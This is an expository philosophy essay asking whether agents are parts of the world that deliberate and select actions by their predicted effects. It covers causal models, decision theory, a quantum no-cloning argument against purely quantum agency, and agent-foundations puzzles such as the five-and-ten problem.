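# Agency as a causal role: are agents parts of the world that deliberate and select among effects?

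## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act. A person who walks out of a burning house acts, but a stone that falls off a cliff doesn't. Both movements have causes and effects. The stone would fall the same way whatever lay below it, whereas the person's movement seems to depend on where it leads. If she had known that the stairs ended in more fire, she would have gone for the window.

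Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, distinguishes things that merely happen from things that someone or something does, and he warns that short definitions of agency tend to miss this distinction. For example, if agency is the power to make things happen, then the sun is an agent when it burns skin, and so is vinegar when it curdles milk. Some writers on artificial intelligence accept a definition this broad. The textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a worm, a corporation and a lamp.

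The deliberative account is much narrower. On this account, an agent is anything that is or contains a part of the world that selects actions by their predicted effects.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give an unusually explicit version of the claim. To work out whether a purely quantum system could be an agent, they list three things an agent must be able to do: build a world model (an internal representation of its surroundings and its own place in them), use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action that comes out best. In their example, a person is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She puts the chance of rain at 0.8, counts getting wet as −10 and exercise as +5, and cares about nothing else. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, for an average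 of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus does better than −3, she should take the bus. Adlam and colleagues don't assume that people do this sum in their heads or always act on the answer. They also leave open whether the process is deterministic or partly random, as long as it isn't too random to be useful.

Much the same idea appears in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what an idealised agent would be. *Boundedly rational agents*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that evaluate the expected consequences of actions and choose actions based on their preferences over those consequences. It adds that an agent with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible action, a limit that applies to any real creature.

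### Four claims in one sentence

The one-sentence statement runs together several claims that a person could accept or reject separately.

One is that the system represents alternatives. The woman in the house knows she could use the stairs or the window, and each of these is an *option*. A ledge she has never noticed is not an option in this sense, even if it would hold her weight.

Another is that the system predicts what each option would bring about. Representing options doesn't guarantee this. If she tossed a coin to choose between the stairs and the window, she would have represented both options without predicting the result of either.

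The comparison must also cause the action. Suppose she compares the two routes and settles on the window, but an explosion throws her through it before she can move. She had the options, the predictions and the preference, and she left by the route she preferred, but her comparison didn't cause her to leave that way.

The remaining claim is that playing this role is what *makes* something an agent. Someone could accept that people deliberate as described and still think deliberation is just one of the things agents do, not what makes them agents. Adlam and colleagues don't go as far as this claim. They treat their conditions as necessary for the kind of agency that interests them, and they allow that other fields may need other concepts.

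### Causal models and the sprinkler

Stating these claims precisely requires a way to represent causes. A *causal model* is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains how to draw such a model as a graph, with an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the rule for the second.

A convenient example comes from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, members of a research group called the Causal Incentives Working Group, in a post on agency from a causal perspective. Mr Jones has a lawn and a sprinkler. Separating his decision from the sprinkler itself gives three variables, each with the value 1 or 0:

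- D, the decision: Mr Jones decides to water, or he doesn't.
- S, the sprinkler: it runs, or it doesn't.
- G, the grass: it is green next week, or it is brown.

In a dry week the rules are S = D and G = S, and the graph is D → S → G. Like every causal model, this one depends on conditions that it has no variables for, such as working water mains and an intact hose. The encyclopedia's example of a gas grill has variables for the knob, the igniter and the flame, but the presence of oxygen in the air is a background assumption.

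An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves all the other rules unchanged. If Mr Jones has decided not to water (D = 0) but a neighbour's child turns the sprinkler on, we represent this by replacing S = D with S = 1. The grass is then green because G = S still holds, and D stays at 0 because the decision doesn't depend on the sprinkler in this model. Painting a brown lawn green replaces G = S with G = 1 and changes neither the sprinkler nor Mr Jones's decision.

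A *downstream effect* of an action is a variable that would change if an intervention changed the action. The sprinkler and the grass are both downstream of Mr Jones's decision, but his decision is not downstream of either.

Interventions distinguish causation from correlation. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that Mr Jones has probably decided to water, so the arrow from his decision to the sprinkler allows inference in both directions. If she turned the sprinkler on herself, she could infer nothing about his decision. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in lectures on artificial intelligence, define a causal model as a model that predicts the effects of interventions.

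The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention, in the technical sense, is a causal process that comes from outside in the appropriate way, and that it has no essential connection with human action. The account can therefore explain agents by interventions without circularly explaining interventions by agents. A standard example of an intervention is a coin flip that assigns a patient to a drug or a placebo. A short circuit that starts the sprinkler would count too, provided it didn't also scorch the lawn and so affect the grass by a second route.

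So far D is just a given value. In practice Mr Jones looks at the sky, then waters if the week has been dry and leaves the sprinkler off if it has rained. That rule is his *policy*. A system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Having a policy doesn't require deliberation, since a timer with a moisture sensor could follow the same rule as Mr Jones.

The graph also raises a puzzle about the contrast between the stone and the person. Its arrows run only from the decision to the grass, because next week's grass cannot affect what Mr Jones does this week. Yet MacDermott and colleagues write of him that "The consequences drive the behaviour", since he waters because it makes the grass green and probably wouldn't bother if the grass didn't need water. His decision depends on *how grass responds to water*, which is a fact about the rule G = S that holds before he does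 anything. On the deliberative account, this fact affects his decision through a prediction. If he replaced his lawn with a variety that stays green in a drought, and knew what he had planted, he would predict a green lawn either way and change his policy. MacDermott and colleagues represent this kind of dependence in the graph with extra variables, called mechanism variables, that stand for the rules themselves.

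They also point out that agency in their sense is relative to the chosen variables, which they call a *frame*. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones's decision would make no difference to the grass, and he would have no agency in this model's frame. He could still stroll around his garden, so he would have agency in a frame with variables for that.

### Defining something by its role

A valve is anything that controls the flow through a passage. A brass tap and the flaps of tissue in a human heart look nothing alike and are made of different materials, but both are valves because they have the same place in a causal structure. Something, such as a hand or a difference in pressure, moves the valve, and its position then affects how much fluid gets through. A thing's *causal role* is what affects it and what it affects, whatever it is made of. A solid lump of brass in the shape of a tap isn't a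 valve, because it can't control flow.

A definition by role has to cover what a thing would do in suitable conditions as well as what it is doing now. A valve in a shop drawer controls nothing, but it is still a valve because it would control the flow if a plumber fitted it. Similarly, Ferrero calls agency a capacity that people keep while they are temporarily unconscious and not exercising it.

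On the deliberative account, the role is played by a *deliberating part*, the portion of a system that represents alternatives, predicts their effects, compares them and passes on the result as action. It can be made of any material, but it must have this inner organisation, which the sprinkler graph is too coarse to show. If the timer replaces Mr Jones, the graph still has one arrow into the sprinkler and another from the sprinkler to the grass, so the two have the same role in wetting the grass. The account distinguishes them by the steps between input and output, and a graph would need more variables to represent those steps.

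A description of the role also doesn't settle which object fills it. A plumber may call the whole fitting a valve, or only the moving piece inside. With a person, the candidates include the whole human being and some part of her brain, which is why the account is worded "to contain, or to be".

The word "selects" in that statement can mislead, because philosophers of causation use "causal selection" to mean picking out one cause among many and calling it "the" cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) quotes David Lewis's 1973 observation that people do this as if there were no other causes, or else treat the others as mere conditions. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) gives the example of a fire that depends on both an arsonist's match and the oxygen in the air, where people tend to name only the match. The observer in such cases selects among the causes of a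 past event, whereas a deliberating part of the world selects among possible actions by what each would lead to. Its selection is then one of the causes of what happens next.

### Rival accounts

The closest rival is the standard causal theory of action, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it as the view that a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. The theory's most serious problem has been explaining what counts as the right way. The woman in the house wants to get out and believes that the stairs lead out, and these two states cause her to take the stairs. That would be enough for the standard theory even if she had thought of no other route, whereas the deliberative account requires her to compare several options.

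Both of these accounts explain what an agent does by the causal roles of states and events inside it. Defenders of agent-causation, such as Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor, reject this approach. They think the woman herself, a persisting thing, causes her movement, and that this can't be reduced to events in her causing other events. Her reasons may influence her strongly, but on their view a complete list of her parts and their causal roles would still leave out her power to act.

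Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps an observer predict its behaviour. He calls this the intentional stance. On this view, the treatment can be appropriate whether or not the thing contains a part that deliberates.

A fourth group of theorists draws on biology. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues defined a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with those surroundings to keep itself in existence. Bacteria qualify without needing to represent a goal. Adlam and colleagues mention the biologist Michael Levin's still broader view, on which even a traumatic memory can count as an agent because it maintains itself in the brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it.

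Part of the disagreement is over which kind of agency to start from. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers have mostly taken intentional human action as their model, and that this makes it hard for them to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Adlam and colleagues deliberately start from the human case because they want to explain everyday human deliberation. According to the encyclopedia, the standard theory can allow for more basic kinds of agency if it is offered as an account of one central kind. The deliberative account could be narrowed in the same way, but it would then no longer be a claim about what makes anything an agent.

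## How deliberation turns predicted effects into an action

The woman in Adlam and colleagues' example uses a weather forecast and a bus timetable to decide whether to walk or take the bus. On the deliberative account, she is an agent because she forms options, predicts what each would lead to, compares the results and acts on the comparison. Any of these steps can go wrong while the others go right.

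In the first step, she uses her picture of the situation to list her options, which are walking and taking the bus. The list may leave out something better, such as asking for a lift from a neighbour who drives past campus every morning. If that never occurs to her, comparing walking and the bus more carefully won't get her a lift. The list may also include something she can't do, such as taking a bus that stopped running last week. And she can describe an option badly. She can choose to walk, but she can't choose to "walk and stay dry", because she doesn't know whether it will rain.

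An agent needs a set of options and a world model to predict the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities. In Adlam and colleagues' description, she makes one copy of her model for each action, and in each copy she models herself performing that action. Prediction fails if the model is out of date, or if it contains a correlation that she mistakes for a cause. For example, she may have noticed that it usually rains on days when she takes the bus. This happens because she takes the bus when the forecast is bad, so walking instead wouldn't prevent the rain.

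She then uses her preferences to score or rank the options by their predicted outcomes. At this step she may forget something she cares about, like the library books in her bag. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that decision theory can assess how someone sets up a decision as well as how she reasons from there. The setup includes whether she has identified all the available acts, ranked the outcomes acceptably and understood how the acts relate to the outcomes. She can get any of these wrong even if her arithmetic is right.

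The last step turns the result of the comparison into movement. Pollock, a philosopher, constructs counterexamples to classical decision theory in which an agent can't perform an action, or can't even try to. Suppose catching the 8.05 has the highest score for the woman, but it is already pulling away and she has almost no chance of catching it. Running after it is a different option with a different score. Pollock's remedy is equivalent to applying decision theory to "conditional policies" instead of ordinary actions. Adlam and colleagues handle such failures more loosely, requiring only that an agent be *able* to perform the best action reliably.

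When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to other regions, such as the hippocampus, apparently as a record of the intended action and its predicted consequences. Adlam and colleagues cite research suggesting that these copies help people distinguish their own movements from things that happen to them, and that faults in the copying are linked to the disturbed sense of agency in schizophrenia.

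A person usually goes through the steps many times. If the woman sets off on foot and feels rain, she can deliberate again about whether to go on or turn back. Her first action has changed her options. Some actions, such as checking the forecast, are worth taking mainly because they improve the next round of deliberation.

### Walk or bus, with numbers

If action *i* leads to outcome *j* with probability p(i, j), and that outcome has utility U(i, j), the expected utility of the action is

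E(i) = Σ p(i, j) × U(i, j),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so if the chance of rain is r, its expected utility is −5r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 10r. When r is 0.8, this gives the −3 from before.

Adlam and colleagues don't give a value for the bus, so we'll use invented figures to show how the woman's action depends on her predictions. Let's assume that she also minds being late, which she values at −5, that the bus has a 0.2 chance of making her late, and that walking never does. The bus is then worth 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

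| Chance of rain | Chance that the bus is late | Value of walking | Value of the bus | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −3 | −1 | Bus |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | +2 | −1 | Walk |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −3 | −4 | Walk |

Her preferences are the same in every row, so the best action changes only because the predictions change. In the last row she should walk even though it will probably rain, because the bus is worse. Her choice depends on the probabilities she believes. If she reads yesterday's forecast by mistake and concludes that the chance of rain is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, she will take the bus.

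To calculate the sum, she also needs to know *how much* she prefers one outcome to another. She likes a dry walk best (+5), then a punctual bus (0), then a wet walk or a late bus (both −5). Suppose she cared less about exercise, so that a dry walk was worth only +0.5 and the other values stayed the same. The order of the outcomes wouldn't change, but with a 0.3 chance of rain, walking would now be worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−5) = −1.15, and she should take the bus. If she knew exactly what each option would lead to, she could choose from the order alone.

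### Does a deliberator need predictions, a winner and a utility?

Adlam and colleagues require a world model, expected utilities and reliable performance of the single best action, which is more than other versions of the idea require.

In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argues that minds are mechanisms in a deterministic universe. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) defines choice as the computation that selects an action by how desirable things would be if the action were taken. He sees no conflict with determinism, since a computer still adds up a list of numbers even though the answer is already determined. In his example, an agent in a simulated world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. Drescher admits that he has no formal theory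 of what "would" means here.

A *situation-action machine*, by contrast, follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A". An article in ArtsJournal compares it to a person who keeps a list of rules in his wallet and follows whichever one fits, without knowing why. With the rule "move right", the agent would walk off the cliff if someone swapped the cliff and the fruit. The rule "move towards fruit" would still work after the swap, but would fail if the fruit were poisoned. A designer could add a rule for poison, and enough rules might match a choice machine in every case the designer had thought of. The choice machine can also handle some cases that nobody thought of, provided its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions.

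A looser scheme from agent foundations divides deliberation into proposing, promoting and acting. The system generates one or more proposals, raises or lowers the weight of each by some criterion, and turns the weighted proposals into activity. A *reaction* is the special case with only one proposal. Because it includes reactions, the scheme applies to almost everything, even a rock, whose single proposal is its usual behavior. The interesting cases therefore have at least two proposals.

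Reactions can be very effective. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates which small change to the network's settings would reduce its error fastest and makes that change. A basic version considers no alternatives at each step, and it works because its one proposal is usually good. A system with poor proposals might need to compare thousands of them to do as well, so success doesn't show that a system has deliberated.

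The looser scheme doesn't require prediction either. When an ant colony looks for food, workers set out along different paths, and those that find something good lay down scent that draws others after them. The paths are the proposals, and the scent promotes the better ones. But the colony evaluates a path by sending ants along it, whereas a choice machine evaluates an action before taking it. The deliberative account requires selection by predicted effects, so the colony's search doesn't qualify.

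A system can have a model without using it to predict the effects of its actions. Adlam and colleagues take examples from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps track of where it has been, so as not to clean the same spot twice, has a simple model but still acts on fixed rules. A robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that will get the passenger there on time is using its model to evaluate actions. A more sophisticated taxi scores each route for time, cost and comfort and picks the best trade-off. This last design is closest to what Adlam and colleagues mean by an agent.

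The ant colony also doesn't pick a single path. Most of the ants may follow one path while a few follow others, and the weights shift as food runs out. In the looser scheme, picking one option is the extreme case in which every other option gets a weight of zero. The weights don't have to be numbers like utilities. A system could sort its options by comparing them in pairs, and in a committee it might matter who voted for a proposal as well as how many did.

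The deliberative account requires an agent to predict the effects of its actions, but not to calculate utilities or find the best option. A taxi that takes the first adequate route it finds has selected an action by its predicted effects, even if a better route was available and it never calculated a utility. Requiring the best option would also exclude most human decisions, since people rarely consider everything they could do. Adlam and colleagues require the single best action, which is stricter than the account needs, and this affects how much their argument about physics can prove.

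### Why a purely quantum system could not deliberate

The argument is that a purely quantum system can't deliberate, because comparing options requires copies of a world model and quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state.

Ordinary thought relies on copying information, though this is easy to overlook. Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone who uses the population of California to estimate the state's energy use, then its banana consumption, then its greenhouse gas emissions. The population figure is still available after each calculation, but an unknown quantum state is used up by the first one. To use the state again, the system would have to reverse that calculation, which erases the answer.

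The *no-cloning theorem* makes this precise. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has two basis states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the chances that a measurement gives 0 or 1. Suppose a machine copies both basis states correctly, so that |0⟩ becomes |00⟩ (two qubits, both in state 0) and |1⟩ becomes |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that the machine's effect on a superposition is the superposition of its effects on the parts. From α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ it must therefore produce

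α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two true copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These match only if α or β is zero. If α and β are equal, measurements of two true copies would disagree half the time, while measurements of the machine's two qubits would always agree. A machine can perfectly copy the states of a basis it was built for, but no machine can copy every state.

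A quantum deliberator would have to copy information from its surroundings into a model, and then copy the model once for each action. If it instead moved a state from its surroundings into its memory, the model would describe something that is no longer there to act on. It could also apply the actions in superposition to a single copy of the model, but then it couldn't tell from the result which outcome came from which action.

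The system could also use imperfect copies, but then its model of each option gets worse as it considers more options. The usual measure of a copy's quality is *fidelity*, roughly the chance that the copy would pass a test for being the original state. The best machine that works equally well on all states makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6 each. For M copies, the fidelity is (2M + 1)/(3M), which is 0.7 for ten copies and approaches 2/3 as M grows. A state picked at random would have an average fidelity of 1/2.

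Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the surroundings happen to contain unlimited identical copies, so that prediction is no longer a problem. They argue that the system still couldn't reliably act on its predictions. In their example, the system's goal is to put a qubit into the state |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. It tries each action on a separate copy, and the two results determine what it does to a third. If the qubits start in |1⟩, only flipping works, so the system flips the third copy and succeeds every time.

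Now suppose the state is √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩. Leaving the third copy alone is better, since it then has a 0.75 chance of passing a test for |0⟩, but the circuit achieves only 0.625. The results of its trials are in a superposition, so it applies a mixture of actions instead. Adlam and colleagues prove that no circuit of this form can always pick the better action, because once it responds correctly to clear results, linearity determines how it responds to mixed ones.

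They also tested four circuits on 26 different states. The average fidelity was around 2/3. Given perfect copies, a circuit that tried out only the flip did as well as one that tried out both actions. They say better circuits may exist.

The circuits in the proof try each action on a single copy, even though the proof assumes unlimited copies. A better circuit could try each action on a thousand copies and use the number of zeros to control its choice, without measuring anything. In the example above, leaving the qubit alone would give about 750 zeros and flipping it about 250, and the wrong action would have the higher count in only a tiny part of the superposition. The system would therefore apply the better action almost perfectly. It would still be unreliable when two actions were nearly equal, but choosing wrongly matters little in those cases. This wouldn't satisfy a demand for exact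 selection of the best action, but it would be reliable enough for the deliberative account. The part of the argument about copying is therefore stronger, because real surroundings rarely contain thousands of copies of the same unknown state, as Adlam and colleagues acknowledge.

The argument also depends on the meaning of "purely quantum", which Adlam and colleagues use for a system that evolves without collapse and without *decoherence*. In decoherence, contact with the surroundings (or the system's own size and complexity) makes the system settle into states of one particular basis, usually one defined by position. They mostly assume that the surroundings are purely quantum too, and that the system has a limited set of actions, none of which always works, since a device that could reset any qubit to |0⟩ would not need to deliberate.

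People and ordinary computers can deliberate because decoherence gives them a basis in which they can copy information freely. The same is true of agents in the Everett, or "many-worlds", interpretation of quantum mechanics, where there is no collapse but decoherence still picks out a basis within each world. Even a small quantum system could deliberate perfectly if it knew in advance which basis its surroundings were in. A quantum system can react without knowing the basis, since a single calculation needs no copies. The distinction between reacting and comparing options can be blurry in ordinary machines, but Adlam and colleagues argue that it is sharp for quantum systems facing unknown states.

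They use these results to challenge theories that locate the mind in quantum processes, such as Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness arises in microtubules, protein structures inside neurons. If deliberation also takes place there, the quantum system can't make the copies it needs unless it has access to the basis of its incoming information. With that access, it can deliberate in the way a classical system would, and Hameroff and Penrose would have to explain what the quantum processes add.

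## How a deliberator represents its own choice

When the woman compares walking with taking the bus, she imagines doing each, though she will do only one. If her brain works by fixed physical laws, her history and this morning's forecast already determine which one. To choose well, she still has to predict what the option she won't take would be like.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function that turns button presses into results. Nothing inside the game fixes which buttons he will press, so he can work out the result of each. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is another fact about that world, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it.

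Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded*, and they complain that most theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself.

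Emmy needs a *self-model*, a part of her world model that represents her, including the choice she is making. The self-model can't be complete, because a fully detailed model of Emmy would have to be as big as she is.

### What "could" means when the outcome is fixed

Some of the earliest AI programs were planners. A programmer gave them a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, and they searched for a series of actions that led from the start to the goal. One method works forwards. The program marks every state that a single action would lead to as reachable, then every state it could get to from those, until it has marked the goal. If it starts in San Jose and its list includes driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable without anyone making the trip. It marks the actions themselves as reachable automatically, because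 otherwise the search would have nowhere to begin.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, proposes that the "could" in "I could jump off that cliff" is a mark of this kind. It means that some available action would take the speaker over the edge *if he chose it*. This can be true even if his brain will never choose that action, which makes his jumping physically impossible. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses uncertainty, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that the speaker could have one whenever he liked.

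The search also has to cover actions that the planner won't take, because the planner finds out which action it will choose by comparing several. The computer scientist John McCarthy makes a similar proposal in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), in which a deterministic mechanism makes the choice but generates the alternatives from a nondeterministic theory. In both proposals, as in Drescher's account, choosing is a computation that a deterministic machine can carry out.

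One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that a deliberating person may be like a child who holds the controller while a video game plays itself and believes he is playing. Another replied that the child's button presses have no effect on the game, whereas a person's brain almost always causes what her body does. Determinism doesn't remove this causal link, because the woman would have acted differently if her comparison had come out differently.

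The main objection is that a mark in a search program can't make an option real. Incompatibilists believe that determinism would rule out free choice, because free choice requires more than one future to be open given *exactly* the same past. "She could have walked if she had chosen to" describes a slightly different past, in which she made a different choice.

The conditional also seems to give the wrong answer in some ordinary cases. Someone with a severe phobia of lifts could ride in one if she chose to, since nothing physical stops her. But she can't bring herself to choose it, and most people would say that she can't take the lift. A defender of the computational view can answer that her refusal hardly depends on her predictions. The man on the cliff would jump if he had a fire behind him and deep water below, while she might stay out of the lift even if the stairs were on fire. This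 explains why jumping is an option for him in a way that taking the lift isn't for her, though it doesn't give him two open futures.

To make determinism less threatening, Daniel Dennett argues in *Freedom Evolves* that not everything in a deterministic universe is inevitable, because some creatures can see harm coming and avoid it. Steward (2006) examines this argument in detail in *Determinism and Inevitability*. An obvious reply is that if determinism is true and a creature ducks a brick, the brick was never going to hit it. In her later book *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward argues that to act is to settle something that was open until then. If she is right, determinism would rule out agency itself, not only moral responsibility.

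The deliberative account has to reject Steward's view of action, since a deterministic system can contain a deliberating part. It can leave open whether such an agent is free in the incompatibilist's sense, but it has to explain how the agent can represent an action that it won't take.

### The choice as an intervention

The simplest way for a deliberator to represent its own choice is to treat the action as an intervention. The woman sets her decision to "walk" in her model and works out what follows, then does the same for "bus", without having to explain how she would come to take the bus.

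*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) shows that treating actions as interventions also affects what an agent should learn from having acted. The paper's agent doesn't know which of several environments it is in, but has a suitable policy for each. It gives each environment a weight, picks one at random according to the weights, and follows the policy for that environment. An ordinary Bayesian agent would update the weights after everything that happens, including its own actions.

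Consider a robot whose charger is at either the left or the right end of a corridor, with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its policy for a charger on the left is to turn left with probability 0.9, and its policy for a charger on the right is to turn left with probability 0.1. The robot turns left. If it treats this as an ordinary observation, its probability that the charger is on the left becomes

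(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The robot is now fairly sure that the charger is on the left, and its only evidence is that it turned left. At the next junction it will turn left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if it does, it will become even more confident.

If it treats the turn as an intervention, the turn has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, because the robot has set it. The result is

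(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

so the robot has learned nothing from its own turn. It can still learn from what it sees afterwards. Suppose it sees a green glow, which has a probability of 0.8 if the charger is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Its belief should then rise to 0.8. A robot that had also counted its own turn as evidence would be at about 0.97.

In general, Ortega and Braun's rule makes the weight of a hypothesis *m* proportional to

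P(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂) × …,

where each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that follows it. The agent needs to know its actions to interpret its observations, but the formula has no factor for the probability of the actions themselves. Ortega and Braun compare the agent to a statistician who generates artificial data from her own model. She wouldn't use that data as evidence about the real source. But if she sends it to the source and gets a reply, the reply is evidence, and she has to interpret it in the light of what she sent.

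The rule suits this agent because its choices depend only on its weights and a random draw, so they carry no information about the environment beyond what is already in the weights. A person, however, can sometimes learn about her environment from her own choices. If the woman finds herself reaching for an umbrella before she has thought about the weather, she might reasonably suspect that she has heard rain.

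*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that interventions also require a causal graph that represents the agent's action. This is easy for Alexei, because his actions are whatever he does with the controller, but Emmy has to work out which part of the world is her action.

### The choice as the output of a program

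Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes an agent with no specified boundary between it and its world. The agent is a program, agent(), inside a larger program, world(). Neither takes any input, so the code of each determines a single output. The agent can read the code of both programs, and its task is to make the output of world() as high as possible.

A proof-based agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". Then it returns the action A that goes with the highest U it has found. Suppose world() returns 1000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 if agent() returns 2. The agent proves both facts from the code of world() and returns 1.

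The statement "agent() = 2" is false. In standard logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000" is also true. If the agent proved this, it would return 2 to get the million. The premise would then be true, but world() would return 5, so the agent would have proved something false, which a consistent proof system can't do here. The agent can therefore make sensible predictions about an action it will never take, as long as it can't prove in advance that it won't take it.

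In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) explains how an agent can control a program whose output is already fixed. Before it decides, the agent usually can't prove which action it will take. But it can make the statement "agent() = 1" true by returning 1, and everything that follows from that statement is then true as well.

Nesov also gives a reason to prefer proofs to interventions. Suppose world() contains a second program, written differently, that always gives the same output as agent(). If the agent represented its choice as an intervention on its own output alone, it would wrongly hold the other program's output fixed. An agent that searches for proofs may discover that the two outputs always match. This matters in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

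Slepnev's argument shows that overrating an action won't lead the agent to choose it. But the agent could still miss a better action by underrating it. A commenter on his post imagines an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs, and is almost certain that if it returns 1 it gets 1, and if it returns 2 it gets 5. It returns 2 and gets 5, although returning 1 would have got it 1000. Both beliefs are true, but the first is true only because the agent doesn't return 1. The commenter doubted that an agent that used proofs would have this problem, but it can.

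### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, it knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Given enough time to search for proofs, the agent takes the $5, even though it seems bound to take the $10. The explanation depends on *Löb's theorem*, which applies to proof systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

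Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof.
2. P gives the $5 bill the higher payoff, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, which makes the first half of P true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its premise is false.
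4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent hasn't made a logical mistake, since P is true. But "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the statement is useless for deciding whether to take it. Logicians call this kind of "if" the *material conditional*. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* defends its use in decision-making. The material conditional works well for someone whose beliefs leave every option open, because she has to consider a case in which she takes the $10. But an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 has no such case to consider.

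Demski and Garrabrant admit that this agent's design favours the $5, because it takes the $10 only when it finds no proof. They also consider an agent that searches for proofs about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first it finds. In this simple universe, that agent takes the $10. But if the universe's code is more complicated without behaving differently, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer while the misleading proof barely does, and the agent can go wrong again.

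Agents that use probabilities can have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result *given* that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions, since its hardware might fail, makes the probability well defined, but the agent can still end up predicting the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It predicts that if it went right, it would be insane and many things would go badly, so it goes left. That prediction describes what happens when the agent breaks down, but the agent wanted to know what is on the right-hand path.

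Another repair, called *epsilon-exploration*, makes the agent occasionally take each action at random, at times it can't predict, so that it learns what the actions lead to. This can mislead the agent when an unpredictable action has different results from a habitual one. For example, suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it. But if the applicant is the kind of person who steals whenever it pays, the interviewer will notice and won't hire him.

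In the comments on his post, Nesov mentions the *chicken rule*, a repair for agents that use proofs. If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its proof system is consistent, the agent can therefore never prove that it won't take a particular action. The rule also blocks step 2 of the argument above. To prove that the agent takes the $5, the proof system must first prove that the chicken rule won't make the agent take the $10. That would require the system to prove its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

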